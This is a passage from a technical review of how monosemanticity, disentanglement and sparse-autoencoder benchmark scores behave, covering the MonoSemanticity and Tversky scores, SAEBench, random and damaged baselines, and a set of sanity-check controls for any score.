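Their results can't come from the formula in their paper, which divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. With that formula, a latent that is fully active on 1% of images would score at most about 0.0001, but they report latents that score 1.00.

Dividing by the total weight makes the firing rate cancel out. A latent that is active on two nearly identical photographs scores close to 1, just like one that responds to every parrot in the data set. The best and worst scores suggest that such latents exist. For SAEs of the BatchTopK type on CLIP's final layer, the results were:

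| Latents per original dimension | Best latent | Worst latent | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 64 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.13 |

Only a latent that is active on very few images can have a clearly negative score. The mean pairwise cosine similarity of n vectors can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), so n is at most about 11 for a score of −0.10. If the activations are unequal, n is the effective number of images, (Σaₙ)²/Σaₙ². The worst latents therefore get nearly all their activity from about 11 test images or fewer. The best ones may also depend on a few near-duplicates, since a score of 1.00 would be very hard to reach on hundreds of varied photographs. Pach and colleagues' main comparison lists only the best latent of each SAE, so it is a top-1 score over as many as 65,536 latents.

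The mean over all latents has a different problem. It rises as the SAE becomes sparser and reconstructs less:

| Active latents per image (k) | Mean MonoSemanticity Score | Reconstruction (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

Pach and colleagues recognised this trade-off and used k = 20 for their other experiments. Jacquier and colleagues found the same pattern with CLIP, where the mean score fell from 0.50 at k = 32 to 0.42 at k = 128.

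The score agrees fairly well with human judgement. Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 images that most strongly activated each of two neurons and asked which set of images looked more alike and focused on the same thing. Over 1,000 pairs, the majority chose the neuron with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56% when the scores were nearly equal and above 90% when they were far apart. This is good evidence that the score measures the coherence of a neuron's strongest responses. The study doesn't test coverage, because participants never saw the images that should have activated the neuron but didn't.

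The scores also depend on the encoder used to measure similarity. CLIP's original neurons had a mean score of 0.01 with DINOv2 and 0.48 with a smaller version of CLIP. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) attributes such differences to anisotropy, the tendency of an encoder's vectors to point in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between two images was 0.52 for CLIP and 0.07 for DINOv3.

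Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs no separate encoder. A latent counts as on for an image if its activation is above its average on the training data. For each pair of images that turn on a given latent, the score divides the number of latents that are on for both images by the number that are on for at least one. The latent's score is the mean over up to 1,000 such pairs. The idea is that images with the same concept also share context, so a latent for wings should often be on for the same images as latents for beaks and feathers.

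This score has a built-in preference for small k. Two images that turn on the same latent have at least that latent in common. If each image turns on b latents and the two images share nothing else, the ratio is

1 / (2b − 1)

which is 0.053 for b = 10 and 0.008 for b = 64. These differences matter because the scores themselves can be low. One SAE with k = 32 had a mean of 0.084. For b = 1 the ratio is always 1, so a code that assigned every image at random to one of ten latents would get a perfect score.

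Filus and Pokuciński's results are consistent with this preference. Among their TopK SAEs, those with k = 10 scored highest. The next table shows what happened to the code for SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on CLIP. The probes are linear classifiers for 100 image classes, and they reach 89.8% on CLIP's original output:

| k | Latents included in the mean | Reconstruction (R²) | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
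| 10 | 677 (17%) | 0.70 | 72.1% |
| 32 | 2,466 (60%) | 0.86 | 84.6% |
| 64 | 3,766 (92%) | 0.90 | 86.8% |

A latent that is off for every test image gets a score of 0, but the mean leaves it out. At k = 10, the mean therefore covers only about one latent in six, although almost none of the latents were dead during training. For a similar SAE on BLIP2, another vision-language model, the mean covers less than 6% of the latents.

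To check that the score is useful, Filus and Pokuciński deleted the latents most important to a class and measured how much the probe's accuracy on that class fell. Across 18 SAEs trained on CLIP, the correlation between the mean score and the drop in accuracy was 0.78 when they deleted one latent and 0.86 when they deleted four, but it was no longer significant when they deleted 16. The SAEs differed in k, the number of active latents. Deleting one of 10 active latents removes a larger part of the code than deleting one of 64, so k could explain much of the correlation. Comparing SAEs with the same k would test whether the score still correlates with the drop.

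### Latents that are precise but miss instances

Coherence and purity both start from the inputs that activate a latent, so they miss inputs that contain the concept but leave the latent inactive. *A is for Absorption* describes one way a latent can be inactive on such inputs. A latent that seems to detect words beginning with a certain letter can stay inactive on some of those words because a more specific latent activates instead.

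Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested whether latents survive a change of wording. They took texts that activated a latent, paraphrased them and measured how often the latent was still active, which they call its sensitivity. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of k. For rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, the average sensitivity was:

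| k | Sensitivity of rare latents |
|---|---|
| 32 | 64.5% |
| 64 | 59.1% |
| 128 | 49.7% |

At k = 128, a rare latent failed on about half of the paraphrases. The number of latents made little difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9% for the three widths. Common latents, active on at least half of inputs, were much more stable. Their sensitivity fell only from 99.8% to 95.6% as width and k increased together.

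This happens because many rare latents only narrowly pass the TopK step. The last latent selected and the first one rejected were almost tied on 10% of inputs at k = 32 and on 54% at k = 128. Paraphrasing removed 94.1% of activations among the latents closest to the cut-off, compared with 0.6% among those farthest from it. Adding a training term that keeps active latents ranked above the closest inactive ones raised the sensitivity of rare latents by 8.8 percentage points on new texts, with little change in reconstruction.

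Some rare latents may represent the wording itself, and these should respond differently to a paraphrase. Sensitivity also differs from recall because it starts from texts on which the latent was active. A latent that detects only 1% of a concept's instances can therefore have high sensitivity if it detects those reliably.

Sensitivity also doesn't show when an SAE is too sparse. Reducing k made rare latents more stable, and in the image experiments it also raised purity and coherence. But reconstruction got worse. In Huang and colleagues' widest SAEs, the error rose from 0.89 at k = 128 to 1.35 at k = 32.

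### When a faithful code is sparse

Sparsity is not in itself a defect, because a code with one dimension per factor has to be mostly zeros if most factors are absent from most inputs. If each of 100 kinds of object appears independently in 1% of images, the ideal code is 99% zeros on average. Each dimension has only 0.081 bits of information, but together they have 8.1 bits and identify every kind of object in the image.

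Scores based on the amount of information per dimension can unfairly penalize sparse codes. If every image shows one of 128 equally common objects, seven dimensions can encode the object's number in binary. Each dimension then has 1 bit of unique information, so SEPIN@7 is 1 bit, even though each dimension groups together 64 unrelated objects. The one-hot code, which has a separate dimension for each object, also carries 7 bits in total, but none of its dimensions has unique information, so its SEPIN@7 is 0.

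Wang and colleagues make a similar case for NCL. Training pushes the inner product of dissimilar images' features towards 0. Because the feature values are non-negative, their products can't cancel out, so dissimilar images must be active on different dimensions. Ideally, each dimension's value is proportional to the probability that the image belongs to a particular hidden class. If each image belongs to only a few classes, most of its values are 0.

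Experiments by Wang and colleagues confirm that a sparse code can still carry useful information. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 86.2% accuracy using NCL's projector output, in which about 70% of values were zero, and 85.4% using the dense output of ordinary contrastive learning. Adding a penalty on absolute values to the ordinary method lowered accuracy to 84.1% and produced almost no zeros. The lack of zeros is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wang and colleagues counted only values below 0.00001 as zero, and a penalty without ReLU can make values small without making them that small.

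With labels, the way to distinguish a dimension that is faithfully rare from one that is active too seldom is to divide its information by the entropy of the factor. The dimensions in this table are all active only on images that contain an object found in 1% of images, so they all have perfect precision:

| Share of the object's images that activate the dimension | Information about the object | Divided by the dimension's entropy | Divided by the object's entropy |
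|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.081 bits | 1 | 1 |
| Half | 0.035 bits | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| One in a hundred | 0.0007 bits | 0.45 | 0.008 |

MIG and InfoMEC both divide by the factor's entropy, though InfoM's shares then cancel out the overall amount of information. Do and Tran caution that this division favours unbalanced factors. In CelebA, the goatee attribute has an entropy of 0.24 nats and the male attribute has 0.68. A gap of 0.02 nats therefore counts as 0.085 for goatee but only 0.029 for male, and the division would magnify an estimation error of that size in the same way.

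## Testing a score on random and deliberately damaged codes

Applying a score to codes of known quality shows what the score rewards. A modularity score should be perfect for a code with one factor per dimension, drop when the evaluator mixes the dimensions, and be lowest for pure noise. Several popular scores fail at least one of these tests. Researchers have also started running these tests on scores for sparse autoencoders, with mixed results.

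### Codes written as formulas

Carbonneau and colleagues first checked how much the choice of score matters. They trained beta-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and code length on Cars3D and SmallNORB, then ranked the models by each score. Many of the rankings agreed only weakly and some were partly reversed, so two people using different scores would often have picked different models. This comparison can't show which score was right, because nobody knows exactly how a trained network's code relates to the factors. The researchers therefore calculated codes directly from the factors, without a network. Their basic set-up has eight independent factors, each uniform between 0 and 1, and an eight-dimensional code.

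One test blends the perfect code v with random noise n:

z = (1 − α)v + αn

Most scores were perfect at α = 0 and close to 0 at α = 1. But DCI with a lasso gave pure noise more than 0.3 for both modularity and compactness. The lasso can't predict anything from noise, but it still produces a few small weights, and DCI's formula depends only on their relative sizes. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score was also too high for noise, because it divides each row by its largest entry, however small that entry is. At intermediate noise levels, scores based on mutual information fell quickly because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins.

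A second test mixes neighbouring factors, so that dimension j is (1 − α)vⱼ + αvⱼ₋₁. At α = 0.5, every dimension depends equally on two factors. The beta-VAE score, which trains a linear classifier to tell which factor two images share, was still perfect. Some other scores dropped to 0, the same value they would have if every dimension mixed all eight factors. DCI's formula distinguishes the two cases, giving 1 − log₈ 2 = 0.67 for two factors and 0 for eight. A small flaw in the test code is that, with an even number of factors, the alternating sum of the dimensions is always 0 at α = 0.5, so the code loses one combination of the factors.

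Three further tests change the code or the labels in ways that should leave modularity intact:

- **Curved relations.** Each dimension follows its factor along an increasing curve shaped like a tangent function. Linear scores such as SAP fell, as expected, but so did scores that use equal-width bins, because most values landed in the middle bins. Bins with equal numbers of samples would avoid this, since an increasing curve keeps the values in order.
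- **Copies.** With two copies of every factor, DCI's compactness was 0.7 with a random forest, and with four copies it was 0.4. Evenly split importance would give 0.67 and 0.33. With a lasso it stayed at 1.0, because the lasso ignored the copies, and MIG was 0 in both cases.
- **Missing labels.** The code stays perfect, but the evaluator has labels for only some of the eight factors. The modularity score fell because it gives full weight to dimensions that match no labelled factor.

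Carbonneau and colleagues recommend DCI with a random forest as the best all-round choice, although it is slow and needs careful tuning. But they tested only short codes, so they could not have seen that this method tends to give very long codes, such as raw pixels, scores that are too high.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *Enriching Disentanglement*, used three factors with 11 values each and defined ten codes as functions of them. They also derived new scores from a logical definition, by which a code is modular if fixing a factor fixes the part of the code assigned to it. One of these scores holds each factor fixed in turn, measures the variance x that remains in its part of the code, and reports e⁻ˣ. The table gives results for six of the codes. The informativeness column comes from the squared error of a linear model that predicts the factors:

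| Code | New modularity score | Informativeness | Beta-VAE score | MIG | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| One factor stored twice | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dimensions in another order | 0.74 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Factors squared | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Constant | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
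| Random | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The constant code is perfectly modular by definition, since a constant can't depend on the wrong factor. MIG and DCI give it 0, which is a useful warning, but readers can't tell from it whether the code mixes factors or contains no information. Zhang and Sugiyama therefore measure modularity and informativeness separately.

Only modular codes can reach 1 on their modularity score, but lower values are hard to interpret. Noise scores 0.78, almost as high as the rotated code's 0.80. The score also depends on units. Dividing the rotated code by 100 would divide its variance by 10,000 and raise its score to more than 0.9999, so codes need a common scale before they are compared.

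The row for the duplicated factor shows that hand-built codes can also expose differences between implementations. Under the usual formula, the two copies tie, so the factor contributes 0 and MIG should be 0.67, not 1.00.

Whether a change counts as damage can depend on the definition of disentanglement. Zhang and Sugiyama count reordering the dimensions as a failure because they assign each dimension to a factor in advance, whereas MIG and DCI allow any order. Rotation is more contentious. Carbonneau and colleagues argue that a rotated code still keeps the factors independent and that a better score would find the rotation that aligns the code with them. This makes sense if the user has labels and can undo the rotation, but rotation does damage the code for someone who wants to read or edit single dimensions as they are.

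### Sparse autoencoders with known features

Formulas test a score but not the training process. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested both by training SAEs on artificial activations generated from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones to match the data, so the settings were about as favourable as possible.

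When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. The BatchTopK SAE, for example, had a latent close to the true direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, some features were active on one input in 16 and others on one in 300,000. All four types then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered only 7–9%, mainly the most common ones.

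Very rare features count as much as common ones in these percentages. Under the formula for activation rates, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well while missing most of the features.

Reconstruction can still be useful for ranking SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues measured explained variance and feature recovery for eight SAEs on the more structured data of *SynthSAEBench*, and the two measures ranked the SAEs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98. But high explained variance does not mean that an SAE has recovered the features well. One SAE explained 80% of the variance, although the average similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was only 0.32.

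### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Real language models have no list of true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with three versions in which part of the network stays random:

- **Frozen decoder.** The directions that the latents write to are random and never change. The encoder trains normally.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.
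- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that determine when latents activate are random. Only the activation thresholds and the decoder train.

The SAE and the baselines were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. For automated interpretability, one language model described each latent from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which of 100 texts activate the latent. Accuracy was 0.90 for the normal BatchTopK SAE and 0.87 for the best baseline, the soft-frozen decoder (0.88 in the main text).

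The causal editing test, RAVEL, replaces some latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score is the mean of two parts, the success of the intended change ("cause") and the preservation of other facts ("isolation"). The other results were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on 1 latent | Probe on 5 latents | Causal editing |
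|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that random baselines match trained SAEs, citing baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the two baseline scores come from different SAEs. The one with a frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAEs on probing but does badly on editing, and the one with a soft-frozen decoder does the reverse.

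The baselines are also only partly random. A k-sparse probe uses only the latents' activations, so a random decoder with a trained encoder is not a random baseline for it. The frozen encoder is the fairer control, and it scores 0.64, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Its latents were also harder to interpret, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

The soft-frozen decoder can also learn. A direction can combine 0.8 times its starting point with 0.6 times any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random starting point has practically no chance of having a similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature, but this rules out only close alignment. When they raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from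 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows a similarity of about 0.3 with a real feature, the editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68.

The editing score also needs a baseline, such as an edit that changes nothing, which would presumably get about 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, a mean of 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is barely above that. In layer 19 of the same model, every SAE, normal or frozen, scored between 0.49 and 0.51, so the test could not tell them apart.

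With three training runs per SAE, the normal version was significantly better than the frozen one in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Three runs are too few to conclude that the two versions are equal in the remaining comparisons. The experiment shows that a score of 0.72 alone is poor evidence of learned features, because an SAE with a random component can score almost as high. It doesn't show that trained SAEs have learned nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs. They suggest training all three baselines alongside any new SAE and comparing each score separately.

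### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained the SAEs normally but randomised the language model. Using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so the input no longer identified the word.

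A language model described 100 latents from each sparse autoencoder (SAE), and the descriptions were then tested to see whether they predicted which words activate the latents. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in many layers, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for the two versions.

Latents from a random network probably score well because the network still passes on the identity of its input words. A latent that activates only on the word "bank" has an accurate description, so its high score is justified, but the score isn't evidence that the model learned anything. Heap and colleagues also use a small mathematical model to show that multiplying a sparse mixture of features by a random matrix gives another sparse mixture, which an SAE can separate.

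The trained and random models did differ in the entropy of each latent's activation over different words, which is 0 if a single word accounts for all the activation and 3 bits if eight words contribute equally. In the trained models, this entropy rose in later layers, as it should if later features are more abstract. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. High entropy isn't enough by itself, however, because the control with meaningless word vectors had it too. A latent is more convincing if it responds to many different words and still has an accurate description.

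The overlap doesn't occur in the smallest Pythia models, where the random versions had clearly lower interpretability scores than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which such scores separated trained from random one-layer models, and work on chess in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones. They claim only that an average interpretability score can't prove that SAEs found what training adds, not that SAEs miss it.

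### The audit of SAEBench

SAEBench is the most widely used collection of tests for SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, set five criteria for its scores. A score should follow an SAE's true quality where this is known, improve during training, and stay nearly the same when repeated with a different random seed. It should also differ between SAEs by more than its own noise and rank them the same way under interchangeable settings.

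The audit covers sparse probing, automated interpretability, RAVEL and two tests that remove latents. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a probe on biased data, for example data in which every doctor is male, then sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) removes the N latents most important to one class and compares the damage to that class's probe with the damage to the probes for other classes.

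In the table, noise is the standard deviation over five repeats as a share of the mean. The signal-to-noise ratio compares the differences between four SAEs with the fluctuations during training:

| Score | Noise | Signal-to-noise ratio | During training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | – | 8–14 | improves | report |
| Sparse probing, 113 tasks | 0.2% | 5–7 | improves | report |
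| Sparse probing, 5 data sets | 0.3–1.2% | 1.8–4.2 | improves | report |
| RAVEL, mean of both parts | 0.2% | 2.6 | improves | report |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | 1.8 | improves | report |
| RAVEL, each part alone | 2–3% | 0.7–1.0 | erratic | avoid |
| SCR | 3–7% | 1.5–3.9 | often gets worse | avoid |
| TPP | 3–39% | 1.1–3.9 | gets worse for large N | avoid |

RAVEL's mean is much more stable than its parts because their errors largely cancel. A stronger edit changes the intended fact more often but also damages more of the other facts.

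Chanin also calculated how large a difference between two SAEs must be for a single run of each to establish it. For a probe on one latent, the threshold is 0.004 with 113 tasks and 0.035 with five data sets. Korznikov and colleagues used the five data sets, so a single run of each SAE could not have shown whether their difference of 0.03 was real.

Chanin tested the scores on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations with 16,384 known features. Sparse probing with 16 latents had a rank correlation of 0.49 to 0.87 with how closely the SAEs' directions matched the true ones, depending on the type of task. But for single features, almost every SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, which leaves little room to distinguish between them. For TPP with N = 10, the correlation was −0.03. For SCR, it was 0.65 with N = 10 and −0.64 with N = 500. An ideal SAE built from the true features got a lower SCR with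 N = 10 than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real language, so this test could not cover them.

Even the recommended scores have trouble detecting small differences. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE three times each. In this type of SAE, the first latents must also reconstruct the input on their own. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants: the four reconstruction scores, RAVEL's mean, and the scores for probing on the 113 tasks with one latent and with five.

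Chanin then damaged a trained SAE in two ways. One version has its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. The other has random weights and a threshold that keeps the average number of active latents at about 125. SCR and TPP use N = 10, and the probes use five latents:

| SAE | Probing, small collection | Probing, 113 tasks | Interpretability | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
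| Trained | 0.858 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.697 | 0.208 | 0.046 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.857 | 0.881 | 0.790 | 0.290 | −0.002 | 0.004 |
| Random | 0.744 | 0.745 | 0.694 | 0.291 | −0.002 | 0.002 |

All six scores are higher for the trained SAE than for the random one, though the TPP difference of 0.044 is only 1.5 times the standard deviation of the trained SAE's score. RAVEL and SCR separate the two SAEs most clearly. The probing and interpretability scores don't use the decoder, so they can't show whether a latent's direction is useful for changing the model.

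The random SAE has a probing accuracy of 0.744, and its gain over guessing is about two thirds of the trained SAE's. Chance matches can't fully explain this, because gains from pure luck would disappear on the held-out texts used to score the probes. Random latents do well because they are functions of a trained language model's activations, which already contain the concepts. A random SAE's accuracy therefore measures how much the model's activations contribute without SAE training.

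Separating trained SAEs from random ones is also easier than ranking trained SAEs. SCR separates them well but ranks trained SAEs badly, so a score needs to pass both tests.

### Seven controls for any score

An evaluator can run similar tests on any code. The next table applies most of them to the ideal code (c, s) for the shapes from the first section, where colour and size are independent fair bits. Weighted purity uses mutual information, and the values of SEPIN and WSEPIN are in bits:

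| Code or labels | MIG | Weighted purity | SEPIN@1 | SEPIN@all | WSEPIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labels shuffled | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each dimension shuffled separately | 0 | 0.44 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both dimensions duplicated | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight silent dimensions added | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Size dimension silenced | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

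The shuffled-label test reassigns labels to inputs at random, keeping each input's set of labels together so that the factors stay as correlated as before. After many shuffles, a sound labelled score should be near its minimum, and the real result should lie well above the shuffled ones. A high score on shuffled labels means the formula turns chance into apparent structure. Weighted purity does this because it uses only the ratios between matrix entries, which are all tiny after shuffling. With two yes-or-no factors and two-valued dimensions, its expected value is 1/ln 2 − 1 ≈ 0.44, however many images there are. With 20 bins per dimension, it would be about 0.04.

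If the score selects dimensions, the selection has to be repeated after each shuffle. The best of 73,728 unrelated yes-or-no dimensions would appear about 57% accurate on the 1,000 evenly split examples used to choose it, but would fall back to 50% on new examples. Label-free scores don't change in this test, so they need the other controls.

A random rotation test multiplies all codes by a random orthogonal matrix and repeats this with several matrices. A linear probe on the full code should do as well as before, but a modularity score should fall if the original axes separated the factors. If the modularity score stays the same, either the original axes were no better than random ones or the score measures only the code as a whole. Running the test on a code with known factors distinguishes these explanations.

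**Principal-axis rotation** turns the code onto the directions in which it varies most or, for SEPIN@k, onto the axes that concentrate the estimated contributions. A sound score should rise only if the new dimensions match the factors better. If it rises without a better match, it is rewarding concentration. In the earlier example, colour and size are correlated and the principal axes mix them, so a modularity score should fall.

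A **random sparse code with matched firing rates** replaces each trained latent with a random direction, thresholded to be active on the same share of inputs. Chanin's random SAE matched only the average firing rate, which isn't enough for purity scores because very rare latents can look pure by accident. The trained code should score clearly higher than the random one. If it doesn't, the score rewards sparsity itself or information that was already easy to read from the network.

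A harsher test shuffles each dimension's values across inputs separately. This keeps every firing rate but destroys the connection to the inputs, so a sound score should drop to its minimum. Exact SEPIN fails this test if each image keeps its shuffled code, because the code still identifies the image, even though the pairing is arbitrary. Shuffling also makes the dimensions independent, which can raise their unique information. An InfoNCE estimate can avoid this problem if the evaluator shuffles the codes for the two versions of each image separately.

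Adding an exact copy of every dimension should leave modularity unchanged, lower compactness and reduce unique information to 0. If compactness doesn't fall, the regressor has probably ignored the copies, as the lasso did. If a score described as modularity falls, it also penalises redundancy, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean the dimensions are mixed.

**Adding silent dimensions**, which are always zero, should not change a quality score. A fall means that the empty dimensions dilute an average, as in SEPIN@all, and a rise means that the formula depends on the length of the code, as DCI's completeness does. The test is worth repeating with very faint noise instead of zeros, because some filters remove only constant dimensions and some formulas ignore scale.

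One test is to set the dimensions that best predict a factor to zero, one at a time, and recompute the score after each step. Accuracy for that factor should eventually fall to chance, and a score meant to cover the whole code should fall with it. If the score stays the same or rises, it can't detect missing factors, as with weighted purity, SEPIN@1 and WSEPIN in the table. If accuracy falls only after many removals, the code stored information about the factor in several dimensions, and the best one alone didn't show where all of it was.
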